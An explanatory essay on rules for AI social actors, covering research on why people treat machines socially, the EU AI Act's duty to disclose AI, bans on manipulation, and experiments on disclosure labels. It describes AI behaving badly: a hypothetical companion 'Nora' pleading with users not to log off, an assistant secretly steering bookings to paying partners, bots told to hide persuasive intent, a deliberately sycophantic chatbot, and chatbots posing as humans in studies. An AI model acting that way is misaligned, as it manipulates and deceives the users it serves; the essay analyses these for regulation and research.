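# Rules for AI systems that act socially: disclosure, platform rules and accountability, and how to tell whether they work

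## What an AI social actor is, and what it would mean to trust one

An AI social actor is an AI system that takes part in social exchange with people. It might keep users company, give advice, post from an account on a social platform, or deal with other people on a user's behalf. Most recent ones run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write fluent replies to what people type. Legislatures, courts and platforms have begun to set rules for these systems, largely out of worry that a machine that talks like a friend can influence people as a friend can, but has none of a friend's obligations. Whether rules can make these systems trustworthy depends first on how people respond when a machine talks to them, which researchers have studied for sixty years.

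### Why people respond socially to machines

Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations in English. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock reply, all without understanding what the user had typed. It could turn any sentence of the form "I am" plus some words into "How long have you been" plus the same words. "Everybody" outranked "I", so a user who typed that everybody laughed at her could be asked whom in particular she had in mind. When the program found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

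Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a psychiatrist who hears about a boat trip can ask the patient to explain boats, and the patient will assume that the question has a purpose. He wrote in *ELIZA* that the knowledge and insight users credited to their partner were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users confessed problems in their lives to the program and still felt a sense of intimacy with it after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, insisted that he leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define as reading more understanding, empathy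 or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify.

In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether people are polite to computers. Students learned 20 facts about American culture from a computer tutor, took a test, and then read the computer's praise of its own teaching. Some rated the tutor on the same machine, others on an identical machine in another room. People usually give kinder ratings to someone who asks for them face to face, and the students did the same for the computer. They gave the tutor an average of 5.6 when rating it on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one. Nass and Byron Reeves built a general theory on results like this one, called "computers are social actors". They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures gave off social cues, so people respond to such cues automatically, whatever their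 age or experience with machines.

That last part has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, compared with 20 in the original. Both groups gave the tutor an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, and cites a three-week study in which people liked a chatbot less with every conversation. If so, people will also stop responding socially to today's chatbots as they get used to them, and some of the rules for chatbots will address a temporary problem. Heyselaar also raises another possibility, that participants may have been polite to both machines because they assumed all computers share data. Both averages are close to that of the polite group in the original study, which fits this explanation, but the same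 would happen if participants simply liked the tutor.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the theory will apply to chatbots, because they are still new and have richer social cues than a computer that only displays facts. This is a prediction, not a finding, but Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review studies in which human-like design changed how much people trusted chatbots, voice assistants and service robots. Many people do seem to treat conversational computers socially, though the claim that everyone treats every computer this way looks too strong.

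Until recently only people could produce long, varied and fitting replies, so readers take such replies as signs of a mind. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds, and warn that it may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer.

Designers add to the effect by giving a system a persona, with a name, a voice, a face or the word "I". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report from Google DeepMind, distinguishes trust based on a judgement of ability from trust based on feeling, and finds that human-like appearance and behaviour mainly drive the emotional kind. In the studies it reviews, behaviour that creates closeness, such as a personalised reaction, raised emotional trust in both robots and on-screen agents, and even made up for low reliability. That ought to worry regulators,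 because it means a company can gain users' trust by making a system seem warm, even if it is unreliable.

The evidence on memory is mixed. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites studies in which personalised health advice raised trust, and others in which users of mental health chatbots complained that the chatbots forgot them between sessions. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) points to an older month-long study by Bickmore and Picard, in which deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted a system and whether they wanted to keep using it. But when *Tailored to you* (2026) tracked users over repeated sessions, repeated contact was enough to gradually raise their ratings of the chatbot's competence, whether or not it remembered them. Competence is different from closeness, so memory may still deepen attachment.

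### Four kinds of AI social actor

A companion chatbot keeps up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Replika is the most closely studied example in the research that *Before Bringing It Up* summarises. Its users tell it about themselves, feel accepted by it, and report companionship and everyday support.

An AI adviser or assistant answers questions, and people act on the answers. Someone with an odd symptom asks a language model whether to see a doctor, and the reply affects whether they go, wait or treat themselves. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use "delegation" only for cases where a person adopts the machine's answer in a serious decision with little checking or thought. They admit that nobody knows how common this is, because most studies rely on what people say they do or would do, and few observe what they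 do. They worry about recourse, because a patient can argue with a doctor and complain to a professional body, whereas a chatbot's reasoning is opaque and its user may have nobody to hold to account.

Other systems have accounts in an online community and post or edit alongside human members. Wikipedia's editing bots are an early and fairly harmless example, although Yasseri and colleagues note that some of them had long-running conflicts with one another.

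Finally, there are AI agents, which Gabriel and colleagues describe as systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. One example they give is an assistant that synthesises its user's voice to make a phone call.

These kinds overlap, because one product can do several of these jobs, but they differ in whom they put at risk. A companion might harm its own user, who chose to download it. An account reaches strangers, and an agent can phone a receptionist who has not agreed to deal with it.

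### The dispute over the word "actor"

Not everyone agrees that these systems should be called actors. Tsvetkova defends the term in *Intelligent Machines Are Social Actors*, arguing that a machine acts if it takes in information, makes a decision and carries it out, and that its action is social if it happens in a setting such as traffic, a market or a family home. Robot vacuum cleaners and trading algorithms therefore count. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno take a similar view, drawing on the sociologist Talcott Parsons. They define an actor as anything whose behaviour influences the behaviour of others within a social system, and add that the label implies neither consciousness nor moral agency. These definitions are so broad that they probably cover a traffic light with a sensor, so although they suit a research programme, they don't help a legislator much.

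*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) is aimed at legislators and sets a higher bar. It proposes that governance treat certain AI systems as a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies when others must arrange their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. One example is a fraud detection system whose flag leads a bank to freeze an account. A market also shapes behaviour, but it does not qualify because no bounded entity issues its "decisions". The paper draws an analogy with the corporation, which courts came to treat as a legal person for practical reasons, without anyone having to believe that companies have souls. Its claim about AI systems is also about function, and it does not propose that they become persons.

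The broad and narrow definitions cover different systems. A fraud detector meets the test in *The Digital Gorilla* but doesn't converse with people. A companion chatbot converses with a user who can delete it.

One objection to both is that a person or a company is always behind the machine. Tsvetkova concedes this and lists the engineer, programmer, client and owner as candidates for that role. Freire and colleagues prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but whose objectives and limits come from human design and use. Gabriel and colleagues count the developers as a third party to every exchange between a user and a machine.

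This reply is strongest when something goes wrong. The comparison with corporations works because a company can own assets, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. An AI system has no money for a court to award, so a law that made the system itself answerable would leave an injured person with nobody to collect from. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could fairly respond that machines already make consequential choices for which no human or firm fully answers. But this seems a reason to settle which human or firm must answer, which can be hard. As Gabriel and colleagues observe, the developer of an underlying model may be unable to foresee every use of it, while the firm that builds an assistant on top may lack full access to the model. It is safer to use "actor" to describe what a system does among people, and to treat who pays as a separate question.

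### Trust, trustworthiness and guarantees

Gabriel and colleagues start from a widely used definition of trust, in which trusting someone means accepting being vulnerable to what they do because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. So the more evidence you have, the less trust you need. Gabriel and colleagues then separate competence trust, the belief that a system can do its job, from alignment trust, the belief that the system or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user.

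Some philosophers think it is a category error to speak of trusting a machine. They say we can rely on a machine, as we rely on a shelf, by predicting its behaviour from its record. Trust, in their view, involves an expectation about what the other party *ought* to do, and a machine has no goodwill or commitments, so it can neither meet nor betray that expectation. Gabriel and colleagues still use the word, partly because users experience the relationship as one of trust, and partly because trust in a machine can derive from trust in the people who built and tested it. The objection does seem right about motives. If a chatbot has no motives, a user who trusts its good intentions is really trusting a company, and it would help the user to know which company.

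Trustworthiness means deserving trust in a given matter. People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or distrust one that does.

Gabriel and colleagues imagine a user who trusts an AI assistant without good reason. She regards it as a friend that books holidays to suit her tastes, but by design it favours airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to her. The assistant may be competent at booking, but she is mistaken about whose interests it serves. She can't easily discover this, because only the developer knows what the system optimises for.

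People can also trust a bot less than its behavior warrants. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which this happened. People played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Some played with a human and others with a bot, and the researchers either told them truthfully which it was or misled them. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared once players learned that their partner was a bot, even though the bot played cooperatively.

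The safeguards that Gabriel and colleagues propose aim for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches trustworthiness. Much talk about "trustworthy AI" amounts to raising public trust in AI. That is a different goal, because a friendlier tone may raise trust without making a system any more trustworthy.

The evidence needed to call a system trustworthy depends on whether trust requires a guarantee or only acceptable risk. A guarantee would mean that the system never behaves in a certain way toward any user, in any conversation, or after any update. Evidence of acceptable risk supports a weaker claim, that the system behaves that way rarely enough, under the conditions tested, to be tolerable.

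A tester who runs 1,000 conversations and sees no failure can rule out failure rates above about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, 1,000 conversations would still pass without a failure about one time in twenty, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.05. On a service with a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. More tests without a failure would lower the 0.3 per cent limit, but never to zero. The calculation holds only if the test conversations resemble the real ones.

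Gabriel and colleagues note that developers struggle to imagine all the ways people will use or misuse an assistant, and that updates can add new capabilities. They also caution that a claim about a system may still be false even if a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make the system misbehave, fails to refute it. A mathematical proof could give stronger evidence where someone can state the property exactly, but nobody has an exact statement of "does not make a lonely person lonelier". For such harms, evidence of acceptable risk is the most that anyone can expect. That evidence is worth having, though critics of European law object that the law treats acceptable risk and trustworthiness as the same thing.

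Gabriel and colleagues want safeguards in the design of assistants, in the practices of the companies that make them, and in outside governance, since a company that breaks its own voluntary commitments faces few consequences. Lawmakers and platforms have five main tools. A disclosure duty requires someone to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which affects what people believe but doesn't restrict how the system behaves. A design limit restricts what a system may do in conversation, for example by banning attempts to talk users out of leaving. Platform rules govern which automated accounts may take part in an online community, and on what terms. Liability makes a provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, pay for harm after the fact, so it promises compensation without ensuring that the system is safe. An audit is a structured check of a system or company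 against a stated standard, by someone other than the system's maker. Only an audit is meant to produce evidence about whether a system deserves trust, so the other four tools can all be in force without anyone knowing whether it does.

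## The European duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design AI systems that deal with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, to systems already on the market as well as new ones. Two weeks before that date, the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm William Fry, in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, expects them to shape supervision from the start.

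The Commission wants the notice to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on a system and adjust their trust in it. That is close to the calibrated trust that Gabriel and colleagues want, but people learn from the notice only that they are dealing with an AI. The user in their booking example would not learn from it that airlines had paid for access to her.

### Which systems the duty covers

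The duty applies only if a system meets all four conditions the Commission lists. The first is that it must be an AI system, which excludes out-of-office emails and chat windows that pick stock answers by rule. ELIZA would probably have been excluded for the same reason.

The provider must also intend the system to interact with people, meaning that each side can respond to the other. One question and one answer are enough, and the system may start the exchange. Spam filters and doors that recognise faces don't interact in this sense.

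Article 50(1) applies only when people interact with an AI system directly. If a customer service employee uses an AI tool to help her write to customers, the customers are dealing with her, and nobody has to mention the tool. But a company can't avoid the duty merely by giving a human the power to step in. The human has to review the messages properly and send them as the customer's main correspondent.

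Finally, the duty applies only when an AI system interacts with a human, so two AI agents that only exchange data in the background need not disclose that they are AI. The Commission's examples of covered systems include helpdesk chatbots, companions, robotic pets, bots on social networks and agents that make bookings. The duty can therefore cover all four kinds of AI social actor.

The Act does not apply to AI systems built and used solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, a team testing whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human does not have to tell them they are dealing with an AI. Article 50(1) also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, but this exemption does not cover police chatbots that take crime reports from the public.

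### What counts as telling someone

Providers may choose how to give the notice, but it must be clear, stand out from its surroundings and reach each person no later than the first interaction. The Commission accepts a plain banner, a greeting in which the chatbot says it is an AI, or a spoken statement at the start of a call. If children may use the system, they must be able to understand the notice too.

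A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is a watermark that only software can read. The Commission also rejects vague wording. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" is not enough, because people have human assistants too. "Services on this website use AI" doesn't identify the service the user is talking to, and a statement that a system uses LLMs (large language models) doesn't explain what that means for the user.

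A provider can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". Widespread knowledge that chatbots exist is not enough, since people may still fail to recognise one. If the general public can use a system, its audience includes children and people with cognitive disabilities, so the provider can't rely on the exception when the AI would be less obvious to them.

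A coding assistant that only professional developers can use passes this test, and so does a tool that helps trained health professionals with diagnosis. Computer-controlled characters in a single-player game also pass if every player can tell what they are. Robotic pets that closely resemble real animals, realistic avatars in virtual reality, and helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may mistake for a person's all fail.

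A narrow exception puts little burden on providers, because a notice can be one sentence long. It may burden users more, because they will see more notices, and the Commission itself warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere. Experiments would have to test whether people behave differently after reading one.

### Companions, advisers and agents

For most systems, the Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first exchange is enough. It considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" for AI companions, for systems that talk with children or elderly people, for long conversations in which users may be in distress, and for advice on matters such as health, money or law. It doesn't say how often systems should give these reminders. The law firm DLA Piper uses weaker wording in *Show your work* (2026), saying that reminders "could be necessary".

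The legal basis for reminders also looks weaker than the basis for the first notice. Article 50(5) makes the first interaction the deadline for informing people, and Article 50 doesn't mention telling them again. If a regulator fined an AI companion company for leaving out reminders, the company could argue that it had done everything the Act requires. The regulator could reply that a banner shown on the first day no longer informs someone who has confided in a persona for six months. I think a court would find that reply more persuasive if the user were a child than if the user were an adult.

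The Commission also wants a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or the conversation suggests that the user is confused about this. The Commission makes no exception for role play, so a persona that claims to be human must drop the claim when the question comes up.

The Commission says an agent must tell people not only that it is an AI but also on whose behalf it is acting. A receptionist who answers an agent's call, for example, should hear both. Providers often can't predict whether an agent will encounter a person. When they can't, they should build it to identify itself wherever an encounter is reasonably likely. The agent should also remind its own user that it is an AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

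Article 50(1) does not mention naming the person behind an agent. The Commission added this because people need to know who is accountable for what the agent does. The addition is sensible but would be easier to challenge in court than the basic notice. The receptionist also still has to trust what the agent tells them, because the Commission asks for verifiable credentials only as far as feasible.

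### Marks and labels

Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and to make sure that people have a way to detect them. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, but this extension did not apply to the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI.

In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how to do the marking. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, around 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July. Signatories must generally use at least two techniques, such as tamper-evident metadata and an invisible watermark. One technique is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) doesn't need a watermark. Many chat messages and social media posts are shorter than that, so a signatory's bot could post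 them without any detectable mark.

Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, to label deepfakes. The Commission counts realistic images of invented people as well as real ones if viewers could take them for authentic. A company that advertises a product with a synthetic influencer must therefore disclose that the influencer is AI-generated. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty could cover an automated account that posts about politics, but not a chatbot's answer that only one user sees.

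The labelling duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes or to platforms that only carry other people's content, although large platforms have duties under a separate law.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A firm with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000.

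National market surveillance authorities, which also police other product rules, do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

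National arrangements differ. William Fry reports that existing sectoral regulators handle supervision in Ireland, with a new national AI office to coordinate them. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, has published guidance for companies titled *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*.

### The rules applied to one companion app

Suppose a thirty-person company in Lisbon sells a companion app called Juniper. Subscribers talk by text or voice to "Nora", who remembers earlier conversations, sends a message each morning and shares pictures of herself. The company launched the app in spring 2026 and licenses the underlying language model from a larger firm.

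The Lisbon company is the provider, even though it licenses the model, because it puts the app on the market under its own name. Juniper also meets all four conditions. It is an AI system, it holds two-way conversations, Nora talks to the user directly, and the users are people. The morning messages count too, since an AI can start an interaction.

The company would probably fail if it argued that Nora is obviously an AI because customers chose an app advertised as an AI companion. Anyone can download Juniper, and Nora has a human face and a natural voice.

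So Juniper needs a notice. "Meet Nora, your new companion" is too vague, but "Nora is an AI, not a person" would be enough if it appeared before the first message. On voice calls, Nora should say it aloud. Consumer law may also require the company to disclose this before anyone pays for a subscription, even if it is obvious.

Because Juniper is a companion, the company should plan for reminders too. It has to decide for itself how often they appear, and could reasonably add one when a user switches from text to voice or seems distressed. If a user asks Nora whether she is real, she has to say that she is an AI. If he writes that he has told his mother about her and wants the two of them to meet, she should probably tell him she is an AI without being asked, since he seems confused about what she is.

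Nora's pictures and recorded voice messages have needed machine-readable marks since 2 December. The case for a visible label on pictures inside the app is weaker, because users who know that Nora is an AI are unlikely to mistake the pictures for photographs. An advertisement in which the company presented Nora as a satisfied customer would need a label.

If the company ignored all this, the Portuguese authorities could fine it up to €120,000, based on its turnover of €4 million. It might earn that back if users who forget that Nora is an AI keep their subscriptions for longer.

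### What the ban on manipulation adds

Juniper could follow all of these rules and still have Nora plead with users who try to log off. The Commission notes that a system can comply with Article 50 and still be illegal under Article 5, which has banned certain AI practices since February 2025. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is higher, at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

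Two of the bans could apply to companions. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator must show that the technique was meant to materially distort a person's behaviour, or did so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also show that the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires material distortion and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique.

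Suppose a user says goodnight, Nora replies that she will be alone in the dark until morning, and he stays for another twenty minutes. The company can argue that the technique was not "purposefully" manipulative because nobody wrote the line and the model learned it in training. This defence is weaker if the company saw that such lines kept people talking and left them in.

The regulator also has to show that the user would otherwise have left. One user's chat log can't establish that, but the company could test it by removing such replies for a random half of its users and comparing when the two groups log off.

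Significant harm is the hardest part to establish. Twenty minutes of lost sleep doesn't qualify. According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, but a regulator would still have to separate the effect of hundreds of small pleas from that of the loneliness that led the user to download Juniper. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't easily solve this problem, because it doesn't list loneliness, and a court might not accept loneliness as a "specific social situation". The ban is easier to apply where the user is a child or the harm is severe, for example if a companion encourages self-harm, but ordinary clinginess will usually fall below its thresholds.

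### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 10 would ban any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This would require less proof than the AI Act, which has a test of significant harm. The Commission could investigate some cross-border infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

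Two definitions would help in a case like Nora's. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. Keeping someone in a chat could then be an unfair practice even if they bought nothing. The paper also notes that vulnerability could come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability, which might cover a recent bereavement.

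It is less clear whether Nora's words are part of an "interface". Rules written for chatbots would avoid that question. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian report on a draft that leaked two days before publication, describes specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships. The draft also blacklisted ten manipulative designs, including constant pressure on consumers to change a choice they had already made, which sounds much like what Nora does at bedtime.

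The proposal would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new prohibitions but objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Disclosure has the same weakness, since a notice helps only if the user acts on it. An off switch at least changes the product, but the people who most need it may be the least likely to use it.

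As of mid-November, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not taken positions on the proposal. It would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so even if they agreed at once, Nora could keep pleading until the end of 2027 unless a regulator made a case under existing law.

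## Experiments on what disclosure does

The European Commission expects people to adjust their trust once they know they are dealing with an AI. The 2019 cooperation game run by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave this some support, since the bots lost their advantage once players knew they were bots. Later tests of disclosure in political messages, live chats and conversations between strangers getting to know each other have had less encouraging results.

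Lawmakers want disclosure to prevent deception, make AI less persuasive and keep users from becoming dependent on it. The evidence differs for each aim.

### Labels and persuasion

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants, chosen at random, that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

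The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this shift, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, even though 92 per cent of those who saw a label believed it.

A result that isn't significant can still hide a real effect, and the confidence interval gives a range for how large that effect could be. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the shift by an estimated +0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to +1.96). At the lower end of that interval, the label would have reduced the average shift of 9.74 points by about 18 per cent, to about 8 points. At the upper end, it would have made the messages about a fifth more persuasive.

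Compared with the human label, the AI label could have reduced the messages' effect by as much as 2.89 points, or 30 per cent. But the comparison with no label is a better guide to what a labelling law would do, because such a law would normally leave human writing unlabelled. Gallegos and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter across a whole electorate. They also found that older people responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

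The study may understate the effect labels can have. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description, and the messages relied on evidence, which readers can weigh without knowing who assembled it. The answers also date from 2024.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report a more recent test in live conversation, run in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. In the test, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and then saw a banner saying the same thing throughout the chat.

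Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the notice and by 13.1 points with it. After adjusting for starting attitudes and topic, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put the notice's effect between −2.0 and +2.1 points, with 90 per cent confidence. Of the people shown the notice, 98 per cent remembered it afterwards.

The notice probably failed partly because it told people nothing new. At least 98 per cent of every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30 per cent of the people who saw no notice wrongly remembered one. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the American study only 31 per cent of readers who saw no label thought an AI had written their message, and the label still made little difference. People who find an argument convincing don't seem to care much who made it.

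People do care about the source of a picture. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence of an event only if somebody was there with a camera, so labeling an image as AI-generated removes the reason to believe what it shows.

Disclosure can also affect what people spend. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) studied the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI in August 2023. Compared with other projects, those that used AI then raised 39.8 per cent less money and attracted 23.9 per cent fewer backers. In follow-up experiments, people thought less of a creator's competence when AI had done more of the work. Backers were judging the creator as well as the product, so AI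 use was relevant to their decision in a way it isn't to an argument about college sport.

Labels can also mislead readers. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, an experiment published in the Journal of Science Communication, Lin and Zhang had 433 people in China rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, half of them accurate and half false. A survey platform randomly added a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The warning lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones.

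Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate machines with objectivity, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, but also with coldness, which makes good explanations less credible. A simpler possibility is that the label just made readers less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had chosen false posts that people in a pretest found unconvincing and accurate posts that they found credible, so doubt would move both ratings towards the middle of the scale, as the label did. On either explanation, the label didn't help readers tell true posts from false ones.

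### Notices about purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the same card with more information added: the position the bot would argue for, a quotation of its instructions, and the fact that it had been told not to admit it was trying to persuade. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, half as much as in the other two groups. People in this group also looked harder for flaws in the bot's arguments, found the conversation more manipulative and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

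This is the most promising result in the research on disclosure, but participants were told several pieces of information together, and nobody knows which one caused the effect. The orders to conceal may have alarmed people more than the intent to persuade. An honest campaign would have no such orders to reveal, while a dishonest one might lie about its purpose, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. The effect might also fade as people get used to such notices. On the other hand, participants had to stay for at least two rounds of chat, and in real life some people would close the window as soon as they read the card.

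*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly found that people who had heard that a chatbot was politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive.

However, warnings about a system's behaviour don't always help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable, an extreme form of the flattery known as sycophancy. Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout, which read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

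A more specific banner warned that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it again than people who saw no banner. But they were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

Two differences may explain why a frank notice worked in one experiment and not in the other. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept a general warning without thinking it applies to them, whereas the card in the political experiment named the exact opinion the bot was promoting, so readers knew what to resist. People may also be less inclined to look for flaws in an argument that they behaved well.

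That is a bad sign for companion chatbots, which resemble the flatterer more than the campaigner. The equivalent of the political card might be a notice that the company earns more when users stay longer and that the companion may plead with them when they say goodbye, but neither experiment tested anything like this.

### Labels and deception

Disclosure has a better record at preventing deception, at least where people couldn't otherwise tell whether they were dealing with an AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people worked by text in groups of three, some of which included AI teammates. Afterwards, 786 participants did no better than chance at telling which teammates were AI. Of 685 judgements about AI teammates, 358 were "human" and 217 were "AI". People also mistook human teammates for AI 245 times.

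So a notice that is redundant in a chatbot's own app can be informative in a group chat. People tend to believe such notices, even when they are false. In the American study, 89 per cent of the people who were falsely told that a human policy expert had written the message believed this.

Several experiments have tested what a system gains by posing as a person. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI, and by 5.88 points more among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The deceived participants also saw their partner as more neutral, which may explain the larger drop.

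*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) had reported no significant difference in a similar experiment with 955 people, in which the chatbot posed as an "expert" on a wider range of topics. Only 45 per cent of the "expert" group clearly indicated that they thought they had talked to a human, which could have diluted an effect, although excluding the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained may have been unusually easy to persuade. They suspect that their sensitive topic and growing wariness of AI explain why the two studies' results differ.

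Whether people think an AI is human also affects how close they feel to it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students exchanged increasingly personal answers with a stranger, whose answers had been written in advance by either a person or a language model. When students thought all their partners were human, they felt closer to the AI than to the human partners after emotional conversations, apparently because the AI's answers contained more personal detail. Students who believed their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it, but they still felt some closeness.

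A much smaller study suggests that introducing a chatbot as human can affect people even when they doubt it. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants told Sam more and found the conversation more comforting, although most of them suspected that both were bots. They rated D12 as slightly friendlier. With only 22 participants, this is no more than a hint that a human name and introduction might keep some of their effect even alongside a notice that the chatbot is an AI.

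These studies compare telling people the truth about whether they are dealing with an AI system with lying to them about it. A disclosure duty often applies where people would otherwise be told nothing, so the studies are better evidence for forbidding systems to claim to be human than for adding a banner to a system that makes no such claim.

### Reminders and dependence

People can become attached to an AI companion while knowing what it is. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one over more than a year. The user recognised that it wasn't human, but still felt rejected and grieved for it when an update made it colder.

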